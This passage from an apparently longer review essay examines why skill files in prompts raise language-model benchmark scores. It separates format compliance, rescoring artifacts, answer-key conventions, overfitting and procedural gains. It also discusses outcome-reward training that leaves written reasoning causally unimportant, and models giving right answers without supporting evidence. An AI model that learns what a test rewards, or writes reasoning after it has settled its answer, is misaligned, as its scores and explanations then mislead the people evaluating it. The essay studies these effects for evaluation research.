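- C: n is divisible by 24.

The intended answer is B. A is true but leaves out part of what the assumptions imply. C is too strong, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.

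Yang and colleagues' preference for the stronger justified statement moves a model from A to B, or to C if the model applies it carelessly. Lin and colleagues' two-way check rejects A because it drops a supported conclusion and C because it needs an extra assumption.

A model that fully applies either rule will choose the same option, the one that the assumptions support and that implies the other supported options. Rejecting C is ordinary mathematical discipline, because C asserts more than the assumptions allow. Rejecting A is partly a convention of the test. One of Lin and colleagues' sample questions asks "Which statement is correct?", and A is a correct statement. The convention isn't arbitrary, since mathematicians usually prefer the sharpest result, but a model can reason perfectly without knowing that the answer key follows it.

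The history of SkillBoost's rule also suggests that the method was partly learning the answer key. Lin and colleagues describe the earlier version in one place as preferring the strongest statement. In another, they print an earlier version that warns against overly strong options, and they report that a preference for conservative options had lost 4 points. These are most likely successive versions, and the file went from one bias to the other before settling on a rule of exact fit.

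The evidence for the final rule is also thin. After the change, Qwen-3.7-max answered 13 of the 35 training questions correctly, up from 8, when guessing would get about 7. Lin and colleagues had blamed 11 errors on the preference for the strongest statement, and only 4 of those went away. The same revision also made the model reason before answering, which accounts for some of the improvement.

A better test would be to rewrite the questions so that exactly one option is true. Knowing the rule for which true statement is marked correct would then be useless, so any remaining gain would come from checking the assumptions.

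### Five checks on a gain

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a protocol for working out why a skill file raises a score. They tested it mainly on 300 function-calling tasks from BFCL. GPT-4o wrote the original skills from high-scoring attempts by Qwen3 models, and the researchers added them to the prompts of models from three families. The protocol has five main checks:

1. Canonicalized rescoring marks the same outputs again, treating equivalent labels as the same.
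2. A format-only control states the required output form without any procedure.
3. A generic prompt replaces the skill with ordinary advice of the same length, to see whether the skill's particular content matters.
4. Rebalanced examples include low-scoring attempts as well as high-scoring ones when a model writes the skill.
5. Portability checks try the skill on other models, output formats and benchmarks.

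The fourth check is needed because the strict scorer accepts only calls that use the label "name" for the function. High-scoring attempts therefore contain that label unusually often, so a model given a skill based on them can learn the label without learning anything about choosing functions.

Rescoring reduced the skill's gain for Qwen3-8B from 11.3 points to 3.7. It also reduced the skill's apparent harm to Qwen3-14B from a loss of 11.7 points to 1.0, mainly because the model had switched to the label "function_name". But labels don't account for every loss. Rescoring removed the apparent harm in only 3 of the 15 cases where a skill or format prompt had lowered a score by at least 3 points.

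The format-only control had a larger effect. The table gives raw BFCL scores in percent, using the skill from Qwen3-235B's attempts.

| Model | No skill | Full skill | Format only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 68.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 69.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 52.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.7 | 76.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
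| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.3 | 23.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.3 | 22.3 | 70.0 |

For every model here except Qwen3-1.7B, a few sentences about answer format did better than the full skill file. Changing a single word could also affect the score more than adding the whole file. A fourteen-word instruction to use the label "name" raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.0 points, while the same instruction with the label "function" lowered it by 39.7 points.

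Qwen3-1.7B is an exception. Rescoring left its 17.7-point gain unchanged, and the skill still added 16.7 points after the researchers removed every label and example from the skill. The model got better at not calling a function when none of the available ones fitted the request, with accuracy on such requests rising from 48.6 to 75.7 percent.

However, that skill file seems to have been a lucky one. Six new files, written from other samples of attempts, changed Qwen3-1.7B's score by between −7.3 and +4.0 points, even though three of those samples, like the original, contained only high-scoring attempts. Qwen3-8B's original gain of 11.3 points became a loss of 7.7 when Qwen3-32B wrote the skill from a balanced sample. The gain is therefore fragile, but the writer, its prompt and the sample all changed at once, so this comparison can't show which change removed it.

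### Where procedure helped and where it didn't

API-Bank gives nearly the opposite result to BFCL. The scores below are the percentage of calls with the right service and the required inputs.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| Generic advice | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| Skill written from attempts | 70.3 | 70.0 |

Chen and colleagues stress that the skill beat generic advice by less than half a point, so extracting it from attempts was hardly worth the effort. But generic advice beat the format-only prompt by 17.1 and 21.4 points. The advice was ordinary enough to write by hand, and the models evidently didn't follow it on their own. This is the study's best evidence that models can lack procedural discipline. The advice did little on the third of the benchmark's three levels, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 2 points and raising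 Qwen3-14B's by 3.

The researchers also tested 300 questions from Spider, a benchmark where the model turns a question into an SQL database query. The strict score counts a query only if the reply contains nothing else. The lenient score first removes any surrounding explanation.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B strict | Qwen3-8B lenient | Qwen3-14B strict | Qwen3-14B lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
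| No skill | 5.0 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 70.3 |
| Format only | 64.7 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Procedure only | 2.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Full SQL skill | 67.0 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

The full skill appears to raise Qwen3-8B from near zero to 67 percent on the strict score, but it adds only 0.7 points on the lenient score. Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from leaving out the explanation, which many users would have been glad to read.

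A format rule from one benchmark can also lower scores on another. Applying BFCL's format to API-Bank cut the average score from 50.2 to 7.5 percent. Translating the same calls back into API-Bank's format brought the score to 51.0 percent, so the models had still been choosing the right calls about as often as before.

These results don't show how much of SkillOpt's or SkillBoost's gains comes from output form. The models tested here are weaker than the frontier models in those papers, and the BFCL tasks are mostly simpler than the multi-turn conversations that Lin and colleagues used. Some benefit from procedure may also remain after controlling for form. With BFCL's official prompt, which already states the output form, the skill still raised Gemma-3-4B's score by 3.1 points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.9.

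If a format-only prompt raises scores as much as a skill does, format alone is enough to produce a gain of that size, but the skill may have produced part of its gain in other ways.

### Splitting a gain into parts

Suppose a skill raises a benchmark's raw score from 70 to 88. To apply the checks together, the evaluator rescores those outputs and the best control prompt's outputs, ignoring differences in form.

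| Condition | Raw score | Rescored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 70 | 80 |
| Best control | not used | 83 |
| Skill | 88 | 89 |

The raw gain is 88 − 70 = 18 points, and the rescored gain is 89 − 80 = 9. The other 9 points came from answers the model already had right but now wrote in an acceptable form. The control accounts for 83 − 80 = 3 of the 9 rescored points, which leaves 89 − 83 = 6 for the procedure in the skill.

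What the 3 points mean depends on which control did best. If the format-only prompt did best, they probably come from differences in answer format that the rescoring missed. If generic advice did best, they come from procedure, though of a kind that didn't require a specially trained skill file.

The last 6 points also need a significance test. In a test of 300 questions, 6 points is 18 more correct answers. Suppose the skill fixes 30 questions that the control got wrong and breaks 12 that it got right. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 100 tries. If the skill fixes 60 and breaks 42, the net gain is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 11 tries.

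The same calculation for Qwen3-8B on BFCL, using Chen and colleagues' counts of answers that failed only because of a label, leaves nothing for the skill's procedure:

| Condition | Raw score | Rescored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Format only | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Skill | 69.3 | 71.3 |

About two-thirds of the skill's raw gain came from using the right labels. The format-only prompt still did better than the skill after rescoring, because rescoring corrects only wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave the right inputs for a compound-interest calculation but left out the function's name. Rescoring still counts that answer as wrong, while the format-only prompt prevented the omission. Rescoring alone can therefore understate how much format matters.

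### Following a format is also an ability

Software often needs an exact format. A program that requires the label "name" may not run a call labelled "function_name", however sensible the call is. Chen and colleagues call format compliance a useful engineering capability, but they object to treating a gain in compliance as proof that the model learned a better way to solve the task.

Strict scoring is easy to defend when the prompt states the format. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models, all from 2024 or earlier, the same questions with five kinds of output instructions. One kind required a JSON object with no Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85.3 percent of its replies with a Markdown code marker. The grading program could read only 2.8 percent of Phi-4's answers in that format, and the model scored 0.7 percent. Phi-4 broke a stated rule, and a developer who relied on the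 model to follow it would have had a broken product.

Mehta measures format sensitivity as the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the five formats. The average difference was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B, so strong sensitivity isn't inevitable. Some of the sensitivity may come from the experiment's limit of 24 tokens per reply. One format asked for reasoning before the final answer, and a model that complied could easily reach the limit before answering.

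When nobody states the format, the defence is much weaker. A low score then shows that the model's default format doesn't suit this grader, which a developer can often fix by adding one sentence to the prompt. The score is poor evidence of how carefully the model will work for someone who reads the answer.

### Prompt sensitivity and rigid scoring

Researchers have long reported that small changes in a prompt can move a model's score by tens of points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the options. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written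 answers matched the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

Some sensitivity to wording remained in the study's human check, in which people judged the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompts. At least one rewording changed whether the answer was right for 27 percent of the questions, and for 48 percent of those from the hard science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. The average score can still stay steady when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

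Other work attributes more of the gap to the models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. The separator doesn't change the required form of the answer, so a strict grader is a less obvious explanation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) stresses that the instability persists in larger models, citing a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model is several generations old, and the studies behind the claim date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

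A language model used as a judge is also sensitive to how its own prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts for judging which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical ARC-Challenge scores from two different judges.

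A scoring program can sometimes replace the judge. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used one that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 can both be marked correct. Its model rankings were almost as stable across prompts as the judge's (average correlations of 0.959 and 0.965, respectively). A document benchmark could likewise accept both "R.W. Engel" and "R. W. Engel" while still marking "$595" wrong when the page says "$585".

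## Why do models not apply the procedure unprompted?

Unstated scoring rules explain much of the gap on some tests, but not all of it. On API-Bank, ordinary advice on procedure helped far more than a prompt about format, so the models could evidently do better than they did by default. There are at least five possible reasons why they didn't, and these lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
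| --- | --- |
| The prompt leaves the requirement open | Stating the requirement is enough, and models guess common requirements better than unusual ones |
| Training rewards final answers or pleasing replies, not steps | Models skip steps that don't affect the reward, and rewarding the steps changes this |
| Conversational habits compete with terse output | Models surround the answer with extra words, especially after training for chat |
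| The model answers before it has reasoned | More reasoning closes the gap |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Reminders to be careful do nothing, and only the missing fact helps |

A single error can fit several of these explanations. A model that leaves a live formula in a workbook may have lacked the information that the grader reads stored values, may have lacked the information that openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas, or may have had both facts and not applied them. A skill file states the requirement, supplies the fact about openpyxl and prompts the model to apply both, so a higher score with the file doesn't show which explanation is right.

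### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements and omitted the other 10, so they could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

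When a prompt omitted a requirement, models met it 22.6 percent less often on average, and 93.1 percent less often in the worst case. But in 41.1 percent of cases, they met it at least 98 percent of the time anyway. They were best at guessing format requirements (70.7 percent of cases) and worst at guessing ones that apply only in some situations (22.9 percent), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

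The format result covers common conventions, such as opening with a summary, that a model could guess. It seems odd given how many marks models lose over format on benchmarks, but those marks can depend on rules nobody could guess, such as leaving no space between initials. The conditional requirements are more like the checks in evidence binding. Checking for a second qualifying row matters only in files that have one, so a model could easily treat it as optional.

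The guesses were also unstable. Success on omitted requirements varied between prompts more than twice as much as success on stated ones. GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" between its May and August 2024 versions. The update presumably changed the model's default behavior, not its ability to write skimmable text.

Models often give no sign that they are guessing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests models on coding tasks with incomplete descriptions. Sampling up to 25 answers per task made it more likely that at least one was right, so the models did sometimes try other readings. On a large share of the tasks, however, every answer used the same reading, so comparing the answers would not have revealed the ambiguity.

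### Asking the model to look

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman ask whether agents miss hazards in data because they can't see them or because nobody told them to look. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has 33 variants of ten data-preparation tasks, using sources such as river-flow records and food inspections. The agent has to turn raw files into data ready for analysis and warn about problems such as incomplete coverage. A program checks the prepared data against known values and separately searches the agent's written answer for keywords that show it raised each warning.

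One of the paper's examples is a file of S&P 500 members that stores all of a day's companies in one cell, separated by commas. An agent that read only the first name in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that tracked one company instead of the whole index.

Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in an ordinary agent loop and in a loop with four stages:

- Plan: the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover.
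- Run: the agent does the task with the plan in its prompt, and can override the plan if the data contradict it.
- Verify: the model reviews the answer alongside an automatic format check.
- Resolve: the model writes corrections for another run, or flags the task for a person.

The loop uses the same instructions for every task and has no list of the hazards in each dataset. The table gives average scores out of 1.

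| Condition | Task score | Hazards flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5, ordinary loop | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The same runs, with delivery errors repaired | 0.74–0.84 | not measured |
| Haiku 4.5, four-stage loop | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary loop | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The task score rose by about 25 percent. Haiku's flagging rate rose from 57 to 74 percent where the prompt gave no hint of a hazard, and from 76 to 93 percent where it did. An incomplete prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku initially missed about a quarter of the hazards even with a hint.

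Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57 percent of the gain in task score to planning, 48 percent to more tolerant reading of the submitted answer, and 6 percent to retries after self-critique. Lower scores on some tasks offset these gains by 10 percent. The part due to tolerant reading does not come from the model working more carefully. In 22 of 147 ordinary runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of structure, and the grader rejected it. The four-stage loop's software removes that layer.

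The 48 percent figure is rough. The researchers could rescore only about 30 percent of the delivery failures, and rescoring recovered half of those. Depending on what the rest contained, the repair accounts for between 14 and 71 percent of the gain. The researchers couldn't recalculate the flagging rate. If the scorer also missed warnings inside wrapped answers, some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 comes from the same repair.

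The comparison is also small, covering 39 combinations of task and prompt with three runs each on only one model. Flagging improved on 16 combinations, stayed about the same on 19 and got worse on 3, which is unlikely to be chance. But two weaker models gained nothing from the new loop. GPT-4o-mini ran out of context, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stopped after about two steps in the ordinary loop, wandered in the new one. Keyword scoring may also favour answers that mention more possible problems, which the planning stage encourages by listing topics to cover.

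Even so, the share due to planning is decent evidence that Haiku can find hazards it doesn't look for by default. In ordinary runs, Haiku and Sonnet together missed 1 of 38 units that needed converting, but 36 of 37 mismatches between a dataset's documentation and its actual format. Both models seem to have picked up the habit of checking units but not of checking whether the documentation is right, so the misses don't look like general carelessness.

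### Rewards for the final answer

Training may explain why models pick up some habits and not others. In one common method, the model attempts many problems and a program rewards it for each correct final answer, so a step that doesn't change the answer adds no reward.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what this does to a model's written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at each point and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. Let p_k be the probability of that answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

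CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was settled before it wrote the reasoning.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18. For the puzzles where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. CIR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. When they added a reward for the reasoning itself, the reasoning mattered more and accuracy held up.

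This fits the prediction that models drop steps that don't increase their reward. A model that solves a puzzle without working through it still gets the right answer. But a model that stops at the first matching row of a table gives a wrong answer, which a reward for right answers ought to discourage.

*LongRLVR* (2026) offers a reason why training might not teach models to gather all the evidence they need. When a question needs several passages from a long document, and the model rarely answers correctly without all of them, the training signal for choosing any one passage is proportional to the probability that the model has already chosen the others. If a question needs four passages and the model picks each independently with probability 0.3, it has the other three in only 2.7 percent of attempts (0.3³), so it rarely gets credit for choosing the fourth. This formal argument assumes that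 partial evidence earns little reward, but models do sometimes guess correctly from part of the evidence. It would explain why models do badly when the evidence is scattered, for example across several tabs of a workbook.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tried rewarding the steps. In their benchmark, an agent must find the cause of a fault in a data pipeline. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table three steps upstream supplied the previous day's exchange rates. They score whether the agent named the faulty item and whether it opened at least half of the items on a reference path of evidence. A right answer without that evidence counts as unsupported.

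Seven models found the cause 48 percent of the time on average, and 15 to 23 percent of each model's right answers were unsupported. All 75 unsupported right answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. On tasks where a number was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 right answers had enough support. The models apparently skipped the investigation when the error already pointed to the cause, as many engineers would. The reference path is not the only valid route, so some answers marked as unsupported may have had other evidence behind them.

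The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B with a reward that included how much of the evidence it had inspected. Its accuracy rose from 29.2 to 36.7 percent, and the share of its right answers that were unsupported fell from 16.3 to 5.4 percent. The comparison didn't include a version trained on right answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding evidence and how much from extra training.

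Showing a model a good procedure apparently doesn't always teach it to follow one. Training the same model on examples of correct investigations lowered its accuracy to 17.1 percent and raised the unsupported share to 52.1 percent. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for puzzles, where a small set of good worked examples before the reward training made the reasoning matter more.

None of these experiments examined how companies trained GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or the other frontier models that gained from skill files. Answer-only rewards could plausibly have caused some of these models' lapses, but that is conjecture.

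### Pleasing replies and conversational habits

The case for blaming conversational training is even weaker. People who rate a model's replies may prefer a confident answer to a list of caveats or a clarifying question, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to answer confidently. A model that has learned to explain its answers to people may also include explanations when a program expects only a value.

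Some results fit both ideas. Qwen3-8B lost most of its marks on database queries because it explained them, and models shown a photograph of several cars nearly always gave one colour without asking which car was meant. These results show that the habits exist but not where they came from. Comparing the same model before and after conversational training would test both ideas directly.

Models can also be too terse, which a habit of chatty answers can't explain. Under an early version of SkillBoost's mathematics skill, Qwen-3.7-max answered nine training questions with only a letter.

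### Does more reasoning close the gap?

Those nine answers are the clearest case of a model answering before it had reasoned, though the skill's wording and the disabled thinking mode largely caused this. After Lin and colleagues revised the skill to require reasoning, all nine new responses contained several paragraphs of reasoning, but only two were correct. Random guessing among five options would also get about two right, so a lack of reasoning wasn't the main problem with these questions.

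Of the two main skill-file papers, SkillBoost ran with thinking disabled and SkillOpt used medium reasoning effort by default, so their results can be roughly compared. If a lack of reasoning caused most of the gap, skill files should have helped much more with thinking off, but the average gains were almost identical. With thinking off, the gain was larger on LiveMathematicianBench (22.0 points against 16.3) and smaller on ALFWorld (13.1 against 23.5). The papers tested different models with different methods, so this comparison shows only that medium effort doesn't remove the gap.

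More direct comparisons suggest that reasoning helps a little. In the study of omitted requirements, o3-mini correctly guessed 44.7 percent of them, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B, though the two models differ in much more than reasoning. On the optimization problems that tested binding, prompting GPT-5-nano to reason more barely changed its score. The effects may be small because, as the low CIR scores suggest, a model can write out its reasoning after it has in effect chosen its answer.

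A better experiment would run one current model at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without the same skill file. If the file's benefit shrank steadily as effort rose, the file would mostly be prompting reasoning that the model could have done unaided. If the benefit stayed the same, the file would be supplying something that reasoning alone doesn't.

### When the model does not know

In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies office skills. The models had to edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and a program checked 7,118 details of the results. One check, for example, awards 0.8 points if a particular phrase is in the right font.

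Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6 percent when it had to write all its code in one go. Codex with GPT-5.5, which could run and repair its code and control Office directly, scored 68.8 percent. Solutions collected from online study groups scored 95.5 percent.

Excluding crashes, the researchers attributed 97.4 percent of Codex's lost points and 61.7 percent of Opus's to missing "implementation knowledge", meaning that the model attempted the right operation but used the wrong name, constant, colour value or location within the file. In one task, Opus built a footer by hand instead of using Word's built-in template. In an Excel task, its formulas were all correct, but it lost 13 points for wrong chart settings. A reminder to check its work wouldn't help a model that doesn't know the right setting.

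These percentages are probably too high, and Lv and colleagues warn that they may over-count this type of error for Codex. They applied the label whenever the right object existed but one of its properties was wrong, so a careless slip would also count. Codex also had unrestricted use of tools, so it could have looked up at least some of the constants. If it hadn't learned a name and didn't look it up, the error would reflect both missing knowledge and a failure to check.

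A translation experiment gives better evidence that names matter. PowerPoint's internal names for effects and styles are in English, while the exam is in Chinese. When the researchers translated the tasks into English, all five retested models scored about 10 to 18 points higher on PowerPoint. The English instructions contained words closer to the names the models needed, and there is no obvious reason why the models would be more careful in English. The comparison isn't perfect, because the translation also changed some fonts and scoring criteria, and Excel scores fell for four of the five models.

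*MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case from Minecraft, where players can make sticks from planks or bamboo. Given bamboo and told to make sticks, agents without a guide tried the plank recipe and used up their steps looking for wood. Agents with a skill file based on a public guide used the bamboo. The agents without the guide either didn't know the bamboo recipe or didn't think of it.

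If missing facts were usually the problem, giving a model the guide should fix it. The paper's average scores for six models, in percent, show that this rarely worked:

| Tasks | No guide | Original guide | Skill file, first attempt | Skill file, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop software | 42.7 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Minecraft | 43.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 66.1 |
| Card and tile games | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

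The original guides made almost no difference to desktop tasks and slightly lowered the other scores. In Minecraft, even a skill file made from the guide had no effect on average until the system revised it after failed attempts. The models apparently couldn't adapt the instructions they were given to the situation. In the last column, the models also had up to five attempts per task, so retrying may account for some of the improvement.

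A test in the SkillOpt paper bears on whether small models lack the knowledge in the rules. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano write their own skill files from their own scored attempts, then compared these with files that GPT-5.5 wrote in the same way. The self-written files produced 56 to 74 percent of the gain from GPT-5.5's files. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from 23.5 to 35.4 with its own file and to 42.5 with GPT-5.5's.

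So a small model can work out more than half of what helps it, which weakens Yang and colleagues' suggestion that skill files supply procedures small models don't yet hold. This doesn't prove Lin and colleagues' claim that models "already possess" the procedures, because a model can also learn what the test rewards from its scored attempts.

### Larger and newer models

The SkillOpt results suggest that skill files don't mainly supply knowledge. If they did, stronger models should gain less from them, because they already know more, but the results don't show that pattern. The table shows each model's average scores over the six benchmarks in plain chat. The last column is the gain divided by the marks the model lost without a skill.

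| Model | No skill | SkillOpt | Gain | Share of lost marks recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 23.5 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | 72.4 | 12.7 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.9 | 64.3 | 15.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.7 | 57.4 | 26.7 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.3 | 67.9 | 16.6 | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.9 | 65.0 | 9.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.6 | 57.9 | 19.2 | 31% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 score about the same without a skill, but GPT-5.5 scores 10 points higher when both have one, so nearly all of the difference between them did not show up under the default prompts. GPT-5.4-nano gains the most because it loses the most marks without a skill, while GPT-5.5 gains almost as much because it recovers an unusually large share of the marks it loses. GPT-5.5 may also have an advantage because it wrote its own rules.

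The gain therefore depends on both how many marks the model loses by default and how well it can follow a rule once given one, so a bigger gain doesn't necessarily mean the model is less careful by default.

Lin and colleagues found that larger models gained more. On SpreadsheetBench, the 20-billion-parameter version of the open model GPT-oss gained 16.2 points and the 120-billion-parameter version gained 26.3. On ALFWorld, the gains were 11.1 and 41.1 points. The researchers report the same pattern for two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but one derives from Qwen and the other from Llama, so size isn't the only difference. The result suggests that small models have trouble carrying out the rules, which a missing fact alone wouldn't explain.

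They also report a modest negative correlation between the no-skill score and the gain across 12 pairs of model and benchmark (r = −0.35). Chance could easily produce a correlation of that size with so few pairs, and a model that starts higher has less room to improve anyway.

In MMG2Skill, stronger models seem to have gained fewer points from the method because they had less room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 56.9 percent and gained 12.8 points, while Qwen3.6-Plus started at 26.7 percent and gained 25.3. All six models recovered a similar share of the points they had originally missed, between 26 and 35 percent.

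More capable models also gave unsupported answers in DataTrace. Accuracy ranged from 19.5 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but similar shares of their correct answers were unsupported, at 16.0 percent (4 of 25) and 14.8 percent (13 of 88). These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The DataTrace models all date from early July 2026 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models is the workbook test by Garre and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra still left out evidence that was in the file. This kind of lapse therefore persists in at least one newer generation of models.

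## When do written procedures fail or do harm?

Skill files can also lower scores, sometimes by as much as they raise them elsewhere, and some of the largest losses are in the same tables as the gains. In the table below, the first four rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the last two come from Lin and colleagues, who ran SkillOpt to compare it with their own method.

| Skill file | Model | Benchmark | No skill | With the file | Change |
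| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | GPT-5.4-mini | ALFWorld | 73.1 | 56.7 | −16.4 |
| Hand-written | GPT-5.2 | ALFWorld | 68.7 | 56.7 | −12.0 |
| One-shot, written by a model | GPT-5.4 | OfficeQA | 50.0 | 20.4 | −29.6 |
| One-shot, written by a model | GPT-5.2 | OfficeQA | 34.9 | 14.0 | −20.9 |
| SkillOpt | Qwen-3.7-max | BFCL | 49.3 | 32.7 | −16.6 |
| SkillOpt | Qwen-3.6-plus | BFCL | 50.7 | 31.3 | −19.4 |

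The same kinds of file helped other models. A hand-written ALFWorld file raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points, and one-shot files raised OfficeQA scores by 18.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5.4-mini. Weaker models following instructions badly doesn't fully explain the harm, because GPT-5.4-mini gained on OfficeQA while GPT-5.4, a stronger model in the same family, lost 29.6 points.

The SkillOpt losses are more surprising, because its loop keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. In Yang and colleagues' own 52 comparisons, no SkillOpt file did worse than having no skill. But the loop compares each new file with the previous one, not with having no file. A file that starts out harmful can stay harmful if later edits improve it only a little, so anyone training a skill file should also run the tasks without it.

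### Fitting the training tasks too closely

Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to skill overfitting, in which a file's rules suit the few attempts they came from but work less well on new tasks. They measure this as the test score minus the training score, so a negative gap is a sign of overfitting. The table gives the average gap over their five models, with the range in parentheses.

| Benchmark | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
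| --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench | −5.9 (−12.4 to −2.1) | −0.4 (−3.8 to +2.5) |
| BFCL | −5.9 (−9.0 to −0.6) | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.4) |
| LiveMathematicianBench | −16.0 (−26.7 to −4.7) | +0.1 (−1.1 to +1.7) |
| ALFWorld | −3.2 (−5.5 to −1.9) | +0.2 (−1.2 to +1.6) |

SkillOpt's gaps between training and test scores are largest on LiveMathematicianBench, which has only 35 training questions. With SkillOpt's skill file, Qwen-3.6-plus answered 57.1 percent of the training questions correctly but 30.4 percent of the test questions. Its test score was still 12.8 points higher than without a skill file, so an overfitted file can still be worth using.

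Overfitting doesn't explain the BFCL losses, though. The gaps imply that with SkillOpt's file, Qwen-3.7-max scored 41.7 percent on the training tasks and Qwen-3.6-plus scored 38.3 percent, well below their test scores without a skill, 49.3 and 50.7 percent. Unless the training tasks were much harder than the test tasks, the files did harm even on the tasks they came from. This suggests either bad rules or a poor run of SkillOpt, a competitor's method.

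SkillBoost's gaps are close to zero, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that their method prevents overfitting. But on LiveMathematicianBench, the gaps are smaller than we would expect even with no overfitting. With 35 training questions, chance alone would typically move a gap about nine points up or down, yet all five gaps are under two points.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They removed the acceptance check and kept whichever edit repaired the most failures, even if it broke tasks the model already solved. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 3.2 to 12.5 points.

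### The 18-character answers

A harmless-looking formatting rule can stop a model from reasoning, as happened when Qwen-3.7-max gave nine answers consisting of only a letter under an early version of SkillBoost's mathematics skill. One question asked which of several statements about a mathematical function was correct. The model's entire 18-character reply was the letter D between an opening and a closing tag, but the correct answer was A.

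The rule banned explanations only inside the answer tag, but the model applied it to the entire reply. A language model writes one token at a time and can use everything it has already written, so it can draw on written reasoning to pick a letter only if the reasoning comes first. Thinking mode was off, so the model had no hidden scratchpad either and had to choose without any written steps.

The revised skill required reasoning before the answer and corrected the rule for choosing an option. The training score rose from 8 to 13 out of 35 with this version, which fixed six wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. Only two of the six were among the nine bare-letter answers.

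The formatting rule therefore clearly harmed the model's behavior but lowered its score only slightly. It could lower the score much more on questions that the model can solve with some work.

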